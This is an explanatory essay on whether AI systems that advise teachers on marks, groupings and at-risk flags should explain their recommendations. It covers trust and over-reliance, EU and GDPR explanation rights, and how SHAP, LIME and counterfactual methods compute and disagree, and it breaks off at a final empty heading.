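# Whether AI systems for teachers should explain their recommendations, and how to design explanations from theory

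## What AI systems recommend to teachers, and what it means to explain a recommendation

Teacher-facing AI is software that gives its output to a teacher or tutor, who then decides what to do with it. Such systems suggest marks, sort pupils into groups, flag pupils who may fail or drop out, recommend exercises and summarise what a class has written. Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people reasons for an AI system's output, or some insight into it. Deciding whether a system that advises teachers should explain its advice involves asking how explanations affect teachers' decisions and what the explanations should contain. One way to choose the content is theory-driven design, in which the designer derives an explanation's content and form from a stated theory of how people reason, trust or teach, and then tests the theory's predictions.

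### Five kinds of output

The most familiar output is a suggested score. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Short Answer Feedback Assistant* compares a pupil's answer with a mark scheme and returns a mark and a draft comment, both of which the teacher can edit. Suggested scores can now be very close to a human marker's. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent mark handwritten computer graphics exams out of 20. On the 20 papers that the lecturer also marked, the two sets of totals correlated at 0.97 and differed by 0.85 marks on average, with the AI's totals averaging 0.68 marks higher. The agent did worse on drawings, and it sometimes matched keywords where the answer lacked the concept. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026), however, found that AI scores could not replace teachers'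 grades, even with the teachers' own rubric, and that criteria involving equations, graphs or uncertainties needed the most checking.

A grouping of pupils is harder to interpret than a mark. *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, 2024) describes GrouPer, a dashboard that groups pupils by their pattern of right and wrong answers. For a 13-question activity on stoichiometry (the arithmetic of quantities in chemical reactions), the algorithm found four groups. The teacher sees a grid of questions against groups, with cells coloured green where more than 70% of the group answered correctly, red where fewer than half did, and yellow in between. Group 3 is red on questions 5, 8 and 9, and the teacher has to work out what those questions have in common.

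At-risk flags are based on predictions. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which ran from 2012 to 2023, gave pupils in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100, using attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and demographic data. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier pupils with very similar records had graduated on time. Teachers also saw a label (low, moderate or high risk) and separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and assessment. The department called the score a starting point for inquiry. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools received no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Tutors at Britain's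 Open University get a comparable list of at-risk students, and *OU Analyse* adds "justifications" for each prediction.

An exercise recommender uses a pupil's past answers to suggest what to try next. *NR4DER* (2025) formally defines the input as a sequence of pairs, each made up of an exercise and a 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, and the output as the next exercise. The recommendation goes to the pupil, so teachers use the system only where they review the recommended exercises and can change them.

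The newest kind of output is a summary of a class's answers. *LearnLens* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard for lessons on rainfall and runoff, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads every pupil's written answers and reports common misconceptions. According to one report, a pupil had described absorption as involving electrons, which might indicate confusion with chemical reactions or bonding.

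### The teacher as a user

The LearnLens team interviewed two teachers, one of whom read that report aloud and added, "They don't even know about reactions or bonding." The remark illustrates what makes teachers unusual users of AI. They know the subject, and they know things about their pupils that the system doesn't, so they can often accept the observation (this pupil wrote about electrons) but doubt the diagnosis.

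Teachers are usually not experts in AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that instructors often worry about using AI because they understand too little about it. Teachers are also short of time, which is much of the reason for having the system. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) quotes a Singapore teacher who completed six rounds of feedback in three weeks with a marking tool called Markly, work that he said would otherwise take practically a whole term. If each script comes with an explanation that takes a minute to read, reading them adds half an hour to marking thirty scripts.

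Teachers also answer for the result to pupils, parents and sometimes the government. Singapore's ministry says that teachers who use Markly remain responsible for all the feedback they share. Teachers interviewed for *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) thought a chart showing why the system had picked certain exercises would help them answer parents who ask why their child has to do those exercises. Teachers therefore have a reason to want an explanation even when they already agree with the recommendation.

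### Forms of explanation

Suppose a system flags a pupil, Ana, as likely to fail physics, or marks one of her answers wrong. The explanation could take any of these forms:

- Feature importance: scores saying how much each input moved the output, for example that missed homework counted most against Ana and her last test much less. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for computing such scores for a single output.
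- Highlighted text: the words in Ana's answer that the system treats as grounds for its verdict.
- A counterfactual explanation: a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to change, such as a better grade on the first assignment.
- A written rationale: reasons in ordinary language, usually from a language model.
- A confidence indicator: a sign of how sure the system is about this output.
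- A description of the whole model: the inputs and rules that it applies to every pupil, for example as a small decision tree.

Khosravi and colleagues point out that one prediction may have several counterfactuals, each suggesting that different factors mattered, and a teacher who sees two of them may find them contradictory. Confidence indicators can change the output itself. DEWS labelled a pupil high risk only if the score plus its margin of error fell below 78.5, so a pupil with a score of 74 was at high risk if the margin was 3 but at moderate risk if it was 6. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to divide short answers between the system, which scored 35 to 65% of them depending on the dataset, and a human grader, who scored the rest.

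Written rationales raise the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. AlGhamdi judged 92.8% of the AI's comments on lost marks to be accurate, meaning that they fit the pupils' answers. But a comment can fit the answer and still leave out whatever led the model to take the mark off.

Explanations also differ in vocabulary. A data-driven explanation describes the model's inputs and statistics, for example that question 9 carried the most weight in placing Ana in group 3. A domain-driven explanation describes the pupil's understanding of the subject, such as that Ana can balance an equation but doesn't convert grams to moles. This is closer to how a teacher plans a lesson, though somebody has to establish that it is true of Ana.

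### Explaining one output and explaining the system

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the model as a whole. In GrouPer, a global explanation ranks the questions by how well they separate the four groups overall. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues expected teachers to have trouble using that ranking to choose follow-up work, so they focused on explaining each group's profile, using the reasons the model had placed individual pupils in that group.

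Teachers still need to know about the system itself. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Tips on Writing Suggested Answers for Short Answer Feedback Assistant (ShortAnsFA)* warns that marking may be inaccurate when several points in the suggested answer have similar meanings. A teacher could read many local explanations without discovering this. Once she knows it, she can rewrite the suggested answer, although she still won't know which earlier marks were wrong. She also can't learn from an explanation of one pupil's result, however detailed, what data the developers trained the system on, which pupils they tested it with or how often it makes mistakes.

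### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, in *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, define teachers' trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability by using the technology in their everyday practice. Reliance is a person's behaviour, measured by whether they follow the system's advice. Trust and reliance don't always match, since a teacher may trust a system but often overrule it, or distrust it but accept its advice because it is late.

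Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the two ways of failing so that experimenters can count them. Over-reliance is making a wrong final decision that agrees with wrong advice, and under-reliance is making a wrong final decision after receiving right advice. These counts need a baseline because, even without seeing the AI's label, the tutors in that study gave the AI's wrong answer on about 52% of the items it got wrong. Those items were hard, so only the excess over 52% can count as an effect of the advice. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

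LearnLens shows why more trust is not always better. With an early version of the prompt, GPT-4o suggested that teachers should emphasise the water cycle, which was not part of the curriculum. If that suggestion appeared on the same screen as the note about absorption and electrons, a teacher who trusted everything on the screen would spend a lesson on the wrong topic, and one who trusted nothing would miss a confused pupil. The two teachers interviewed trusted summaries of what pupils had written but were wary of advice on what to do next. An explanation that only raised their trust in everything on the screen would have made them worse at judging what to rely on.

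Some experimental evidence supports the worry, though it comes from students, not teachers. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates solved programming problems with an assistant that gave both accurate and misleading recommendations. Over-reliance was correlated with high trust and satisfaction after the task, but the trust may have come from not noticing the errors. Either way, judged by satisfaction alone, the assistant would have seemed to work well for the over-reliant students. An explanation can have three separate effects on teachers: they may like it, it may raise their trust, and it may help them accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Only the last requires the researcher to know which suggestions were right.

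### What a teacher holding one flag needs to know

Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, work through a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts who will fail a final physics exam. Its developers test it on 1,000 students, with these results:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to fail | 30 | 50 | 80 |
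| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system classifies 930 of the 1,000 students correctly, an accuracy of 93%. A system that never flagged anybody would have an accuracy of 95%, because 950 students pass. The system flags 30 of the 50 students who fail, so its sensitivity is 60%. It flags 80 students in total, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Of the 920 students it does not flag, 20 fail, or about 2.2%.

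The accuracy figure is nearly useless to a teacher with one flagged student, but the precision figure is a reasonable start. A precision of 37.5% means that the flag is more likely wrong than right, but also that the student's chance of failing is 7.5 times the average of 5%. At that precision, an intervention is worthwhile if its benefit to a student who would otherwise fail is more than about 2.7 times the burden it imposes. A ten-minute conversation easily meets this condition, but summer school for 80 students, 50 of whom would have passed anyway, may not.

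Kieser and colleagues object that precision is an average over many students, while the teacher has to decide about one. They want systems to report the uncertainty of each prediction. This seems right, but a figure for one student is still a frequency among similar cases, as the definition of the DEWS score shows, and its usefulness depends on which cases the system counts as similar. Precision also depends on the share of students who fail. If the same system kept its sensitivity and its rate of false alarms in a school where 200 of 1,000 students fail, it would flag 120 students correctly and about 42 wrongly, so 74% of its flags would be right. The teacher therefore needs to know how often flags are right for students like hers.

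She also needs to know what the flag is based on. The hypothetical system measures knowledge of physics and knowledge of how to solve problems, and a student who is weak in the first needs different help from one who is weak in the second. If the flag is based on a test that the student sat with a fever, the teacher can discount it. But the system can produce feature-importance scores for the 50 wrong flags as readily as for the 30 right ones, and the scores alone won't show her whether a flag is right. They help her judge it to the extent that she can check them against information that the system doesn't have. For the 20 students the system missed, there is no flag to explain. Kieser and colleagues suggest that a highly uncertain prediction of a pass should also prompt the teacher to look more closely, which she can do only if the system shows how uncertain it is about students it has not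 flagged.

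## The reasons for and against explaining, and what the law requires

People who want AI systems in schools to come with explanations mostly give four reasons: teachers must answer for their decisions, people have a right to contest wrong decisions, teachers need explanations to exercise professional judgement, and explanations help detect errors and bias. All four are good reasons to give teachers some information, but not all of them are reasons to explain each suggestion.

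### Arguments for explaining

One argument for explaining recommendations is accountability. A teacher who acts on a system's suggestion has to justify the result to the pupil and often to the parents, which she can't do without reasons. Since the suggestion came from the system, the argument goes, the system should supply them. Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in education*, list accountability first among the needs that set education apart. Their report was written by a group within the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community of educators.

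The last step of this argument is weak. The teacher owes Ana's parents a reason for the mark, and if she has read Ana's answer against the mark scheme, she already has one. If she hasn't, the system's rationale lets her recite a reason that she can't defend when the parents ask a second question. The argument works better for predictions. A dropout score depends on how earlier pupils fared, so nobody can reconstruct it by looking at the pupil. A teacher who has to tell parents why their son is on a list therefore needs the system's reasons. Bellas and colleagues also mention a separate duty to explain why the teacher uses the tool at all, and explaining a single output doesn't help with that.

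In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' organisation BEUC argues that whoever uses an AI system must disclose the grounds for its decisions, because people should be able to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions and can't do so without knowing the reasons for them. For marks, the claim that people need to know the reasons is too strong. Ana can contest a mark of 1 out of 3 by pointing to the mark scheme and her answer, without knowing anything about the program. If the system predicts that she will fail, she has nothing to point to, since she hasn't failed anything yet. But if she learns that her score counted two changes of school when she changed only once, she can challenge it.

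Sometimes a description of the whole method is enough for people to object to a system, without an explanation of any individual decision. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled exams, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, set A-level grades with a statistical model that lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Ofqual published the method with the results, and critics could see from this that a pupil's grade depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. The government dropped the model within a week.

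To use her professional judgement, a teacher has to combine the system's suggestion with things she knows about the pupil that aren't in the system's data. To do this well, she has to know what the suggestion is based on. Suppose she has noticed that Ana is often absent and then sees that the system has flagged Ana. If the flag is based mostly on attendance, it repeats evidence she already has, and she will be overconfident if she treats it as a second opinion. If it is based on test scores, it gives her new information. This is probably the most convincing of the four arguments, and it requires only a list of the inputs with some indication of their weight. It matters less for marking, where the teacher and the system are both assessing the same answer.

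The last argument for explaining is that systems make mistakes and treat some groups unfairly, and that people who see what an output is based on will notice these problems. Explanations can expose crude errors, such as a comment that awards a mark for a keyword when the concept is missing, but they are a poor way to detect bias. Suppose that, among pupils who would pass, a system wrongly flags 10% of those in one group and 5% of those in another. A teacher with 15 such pupils from each group will see, on average, 1.5 wrong flags in the first and 0.75 in the second, a difference she can't distinguish from chance. Bellas and colleagues suggest testing whether learners from different backgrounds receive similar feedback. That test compares outputs across many pupils and needs no explanations, although feature importance may afterwards help developers find the cause of a difference.

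### Objections and replies

If a marking tool is wrong on one script in twenty and each explanation takes a minute to read, a teacher spends twenty minutes reading for each error, and she catches it only if the explanation reveals it. For a three-line answer, she would do better to read the answer itself. Showing explanations only on request, or only where the system is unsure, saves most of the time. But she will tend to ask for reasons when she already has doubts, so errors that look right will go unchecked. The time explanations take is a reason not to explain everything at the same length, but a weak reason to leave out one paragraph about a flag that could send a pupil to summer school.

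A more serious worry is that a fluent reason may persuade teachers whether or not it is right, as some experiments outside education suggest. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, and a teacher who sees no explanations accepts 80% of its right suggestions and half of its wrong ones. If she finds the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong suggestion, and ends up wrong whenever she rejects a right one, she makes 72 + 5 = 77 right decisions. If explanations then raise her acceptance of right and wrong suggestions alike by 10 percentage points, she makes 81 + 4 = 85. The explanations improve her total, but she now accepts six wrong suggestions instead of five, and she could have scored 90 by accepting everything without reading.

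Some reasons, however, are much easier to check than others. A teacher can see at a glance that an answer doesn't mention friction, but she would have to mark it again to verify that it "shows limited understanding of forces". A designer who takes the objection seriously will leave out general verdicts and keep the claims that refer to a specific place in the pupil's work.

An explanation may also misstate what the model did, so researchers test explanations for faithfulness. How much this matters depends on what the teacher wants the explanation for. If the program's explanation for deducting a mark is that Ana left out the units, and she did, the teacher can fairly deduct it even if the program did so for another reason. But a false explanation is worse than none if the teacher wants to know whether a flag counts attendance twice, or if anyone is checking the model for bias.

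Others prefer error rates to reasons. Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical early-warning system in which 37.5% of the flags were right, and that figure is a better guide to how seriously to take a flag than a list of features is. They make uncertainty, explainability and human responsibility joint conditions for the legitimate use of AI in education. They are right to ask for both error rates and reasons, because a teacher who has never met the pupils can do little more than apply the error rate, while one who has taught them for two years can use the reasons to decide which flags to doubt.

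### A simpler model, or no recommendation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to adding explanations to opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that such an explanation is a second model that approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about it the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

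The standard defence of complex models is that simple ones predict less well. Bellas and colleagues state this trade-off as a general rule for complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It has three if-then rules, uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and predicts about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use.

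Early-warning systems use this sort of data, such as attendance, suspensions and test results. If a school can get a short points table that is as accurate as its black-box model, it should use the table. Teachers can then see exactly why a pupil was flagged, and if the table includes the pupil's sex, anyone can see that and object. Someone has to check that the table is as accurate for the school's own pupils.

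Rudin's case is much weaker for marking, because a short list of rules alone can't mark an essay. The system can still be partly transparent if a language model judges only whether each of four required points is in the answer, and a sum the teacher can see turns those judgements into a mark. How the model made each judgement stays opaque, but the teacher can check four specific judgements more easily than a single overall mark.

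Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Australia, would remove the recommendation. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that a system which picks one option and then justifies it does too little to support how people make decisions, which is by comparing options. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person puts forward the options and the system gives evidence for and against each without choosing. For a borderline answer, the teacher would see which parts fit 2 marks and which fit 3, but no suggested mark. She would therefore have no mark to anchor on or accept without thinking.

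She would also have saved less time, and teachers won't weigh evidence on both sides of 150 short answers. Leaving out the recommendation doesn't make the system neutral either. If it lists four points in favour of 2 marks and one in favour of 3, most readers will infer that 2 is the recommended mark. Miller's design suits rare, important decisions, such as a borderline final grade or a place on a support programme, where the extra minutes are easy to justify.

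### Which educational uses the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable, as Bellas and colleagues note, so it doesn't settle this argument. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and point 3 has four entries on education. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page.

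| Entry | Listed use | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions | Evaluating university applications | Suggesting universities to a pupil |
| 3(b) | Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning | Proposing grades for tests that count towards a final mark | Pronunciation feedback that only the pupil uses |
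| 3(c) | Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Suggesting courses for the student's own use |
| 3(d) | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Watching candidates in an online exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

Kieser and colleagues took the Act to cover all AI in education and asked for a finer division. The Commission's examples partly provide one. For tools that advise teachers on pupils' work, the dividing line is mostly whether the output affects a grade. A tool can count even if the teacher makes the final decision, since the Commission's own example is a system that *proposes* grades. A learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress after each unit also counts if the teacher uses the reports to set end-of-year grades. A companion that adapts material for pupils with dyslexia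 or autism doesn't count, although it informs the teacher's instruction. That is a generous reading, since the Act's entry expressly includes steering the learning process.

None of the examples is an at-risk flag. A flag that helps to decide which course a pupil may enter presumably falls under 3(c), but one that only prompts a conversation may fall outside the list. The Commission's page doesn't settle the question, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that their examples are not exhaustive.

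Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems, such as one that only averages grades or one that checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk (*Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of Article 6). Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from personal data, for instance to predict performance or behaviour. A listed system that predicts a pupil's prospects from her records is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

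### What the teacher gets and what the pupil gets

The provider that develops the system has duties to the "deployer" that uses it, usually the school, and the school has duties to the pupil. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, which covers the provider's duties to the deployer, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This is partly to help deployers meet their own obligations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 72*).

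The Act requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and by what measure. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". This clause doesn't require providers to build explainability techniques, though *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, recommends them as a way to meet it.

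Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system, in practice often the teacher. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system so that this person can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. This person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The Article mentions as a particular concern systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, as teacher-facing AI does.

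These duties can conflict. If a provider adds a fluent rationale to help teachers interpret the output, and it leads them to accept more wrong marks, the provider has made automation bias worse. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for requiring only that people can be aware of the bias, and for placing that duty mainly on providers, although the work setting also contributes to the bias. They want technical standards to refer to the research on how people use AI.

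Such standards would narrow a gap. A provider can report accuracy, write clear instructions and attach a rationale to every mark without anybody knowing whether the rationales lead teachers to reject more of the wrong marks. Finding out means measuring appropriate reliance with and without the explanation, which Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require. A school choosing a system can still ask for this measurement.

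Article 26 requires the school to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bellas and colleagues add that the competence has to fit the task: a subject teacher can check the grade on an essay, but checking that admissions are fair requires someone who understands measures of fairness. Public authorities must also comply with registration duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The law firm activeMind.legal reproduces a paragraph that requires the school to tell pupils when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

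Only Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of a decision, and that right belongs to the pupil. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

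The teacher has no such right against the provider, and she may well have to write the explanation herself. It could be quite short. She could write that the program suggested 11 out of 20, that she read the paper and raised the mark to 13, and that the pupil lost the remaining marks on two questions where they gave no working. This explanation doesn't describe how the model works internally, and a teacher could not have written it without reading the paper, even if the program had given her a rationale.

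### When the AI Act's rules apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published on 24 July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The new date applies to Articles 13, 14 and 26. Bellas and colleagues give August 2026 because they wrote before the change.

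Systems already in use by the new date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, so a marking tool already on sale to state schools may have until then. Schools that use AI already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although under the Omnibus they needn't guarantee any specific level.

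FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general starting date unchanged for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date as 2 August 2026, so the pupil's right to an explanation already applies, at least formally. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A school could therefore argue today that no system is high-risk yet, and the pupil could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. Neither the Omnibus nor Article 86 resolves this.

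### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved, at least for decisions of this kind.

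Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU largely answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

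The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, and a plausible rationale that a language model writes afterwards would seem to fall short. However, the ruling helps pupils only if Article 22 covers the decision, and a school will usually say that its teachers make the decisions. The strength of that defence depends on how well the teachers review the system's output. Data protection authorities have long held that merely signing off an output doesn't count as human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in 2023, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. If a teacher accepts every suggested grade without checking it, Article 22 may therefore still apply.

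Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concluded that the new right can be useful even if the GDPR already contains one. Schools are a good example, since teachers nearly always decide how to use an output about a pupil.

### Guidance in Britain and the United States

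Neither country has an equivalent of Article 86 for schools. England relies instead on the user's responsibility. Under the Department for Education's policy on generative AI, as revised in 2025, teachers and their schools remain responsible for the quality of what they produce, whatever tools they use. The department's product safety expectations of January 2025 cover areas such as filtering, monitoring, security and testing, but do not include giving a reason with each output. Ofqual said in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Under British data protection law, it now matters whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, so there too much depends on whether the teacher actually reads the work.

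The US Department of Education comes closer to asking for explanations, but only in guidance. Its 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* called for systems that teachers can inspect, understand and override. In a July 2025 letter on spending federal grants on AI, the department listed transparency and explainability among its principles of responsible use, but didn't define explainability. The regulations for the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 are older and have more legal force. They require schools to respond to reasonable requests from parents to explain and interpret their child's education records. If a school keeps an AI system's risk score in a pupil's record, her parents can presumably ask what it means, so staff will need to be able to explain it.

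## How explanations are computed, and whether they match the model

A complex model produces a mark or a risk score without reasons, so anyone who wants an explanation has to compute it separately or have a language model write it. Different methods often give different reasons for the same output, and a teacher who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it describes what the model did.

### SHAP

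Suppose an early-warning system uses two inputs, absences and quiz scores, and puts Ana's risk of failing at 60%. If it knew neither input, it would give her the baseline risk of 20%. It would say 35% if it knew only her absences and 30% if it knew only her quiz scores. An explanation has to divide the rise of 40 percentage points between the two inputs, but each input's share depends on which one the system learns first:

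| Order | Absences add | Quiz scores add |
|---|---|---|
| Absences first | 15 | 25 |
| Quiz scores first | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

SHAP, which the pupil-grouping dashboard GrouPer also uses, reports the averages. They are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. With n inputs, the value for input i is

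φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those inputs. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so absences contribute ½(35 − 20) + ½(60 − 30) = 22.5 points.

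*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that only Shapley values combine certain desirable properties. One is that the contributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline, as 22.5 and 17.5 add up to 40 here. Another is that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every set, that input's score can't fall. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to define v, and this choice affects the scores. A model built for two inputs can't run on one, so the software has to fill in the other. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, uses values from a sample of other pupils. Ana's scores therefore depend on who is in the sample, and the software may try combinations that no real pupil has, such as forty absences and a complete set of quizzes.

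The scores are also easy to misread. Replacing Ana's absences with those of other pupils would lower her predicted risk from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points, but SHAP gives her absences a score of 22.5. The figures differ because absences and low quiz scores together add 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 15 points equally between them. Neither figure measures how much Ana would benefit from better attendance, since the model has learned what correlates with failure, not what causes it.

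### LIME

LIME explains Ana's flag by approximating the model in her neighbourhood:

1. Start from Ana's record.
2. Create thousands of artificial pupils by varying her values, for instance giving her a few more absences or slightly lower quiz scores.
3. Run the model on each of them.
4. Give the most weight to the artificial pupils who are most like Ana.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the weighted results and read off its coefficients.

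A coefficient from LIME's regression is a slope, which measures how much the predicted risk changes when one input changes slightly. SHAP compares Ana with other pupils, so the two methods can give different results even if both work perfectly. Suppose the model raises the risk sharply once a pupil has more than 10 absences, further absences make no difference, and Ana has 25. SHAP will give absences a large score, because most pupils have fewer than 10. LIME will give them a score near zero, because Ana's risk would be the same with 24 or 26. A teacher needs the SHAP score to understand why Ana is on the list, and the LIME score to see whether a slight improvement would take her off it.

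LIME's explanations also depend on its settings. By default, it sorts numeric inputs into four bands before fitting the regression, so the coefficients refer to those bands and are not slopes.

Both methods also rely on random sampling, so their scores vary slightly between runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this on a model that predicts income from US census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people, but depending on the bands, 45 to 94% kept the same prediction and got a substantially different SHAP score for age. This isn't an error in SHAP, because the model received different ages. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. If the same holds for school data, a dashboard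 would do better to list the main reasons in order than to show a teacher that absences account for 22.5 points.

### Searching for a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, the software looks for the smallest change to Ana's record that would stop the system from flagging her. It typically minimises the sum of two terms, a penalty for records that would still be flagged and a measure of distance from the original record. DiCE, a common method, returns several counterfactuals and adds a term that favours differences among them. The developer can also lock inputs that Ana can't change, such as last year's grades.

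The result depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the system flags pupils at a risk of 50% or more, so Ana's risk has to fall by more than 10 percentage points. If each absence fewer lowers it by 2 points and each extra quiz mark lowers it by 1, either 6 fewer absences or 11 more marks would be enough. In raw units, the change in absences is smaller. But if absences typically vary by 6 from pupil to pupil and quiz marks by 22, then 6 absences is a full typical difference and 11 marks is only half of one, so a search that adjusts for this variation will return the marks.

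Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed record and seeing whether the flag disappears. A counterfactual that passes this test is true of the model, though it may be useless to the teacher or leave out most of what raised Ana's risk.

### How far explainers disagree about the same students

In the best-known comparison of explanation methods in education, *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five massive open online courses (MOOCs). They explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME, two versions of SHAP and two counterfactual methods, and converted all the results into feature-importance scores. The methods gave different scores for the same model's predictions about the same students. Scores from one method on different courses were more alike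 than scores from different methods on one course, so the explanations depended more on the method than on the course.

*Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on nine courses, again found that LIME and SHAP picked out very different features. Some of the difference comes from settings, since LIME reports only ten features by default, while SHAP spread small scores over many of the 110. But such settings don't explain why the two methods sometimes disagreed about whether a feature counted towards passing or failing. In one pair of courses, looking at quizzes early counted towards passing according to LIME and towards failing according to SHAP. An instructor could reasonably have encouraged or discouraged early starts, depending on which chart they saw.

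*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites similar disagreements between explainers in fields outside education. It then keeps SHAP fixed, varies the model, and finds that models of different types can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP scores. If a vendor replaces its model with another type that flags the same pupils, the reasons on the teacher's screen may therefore change even though nothing about the pupils has changed.

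### Asking educators which explanation is right

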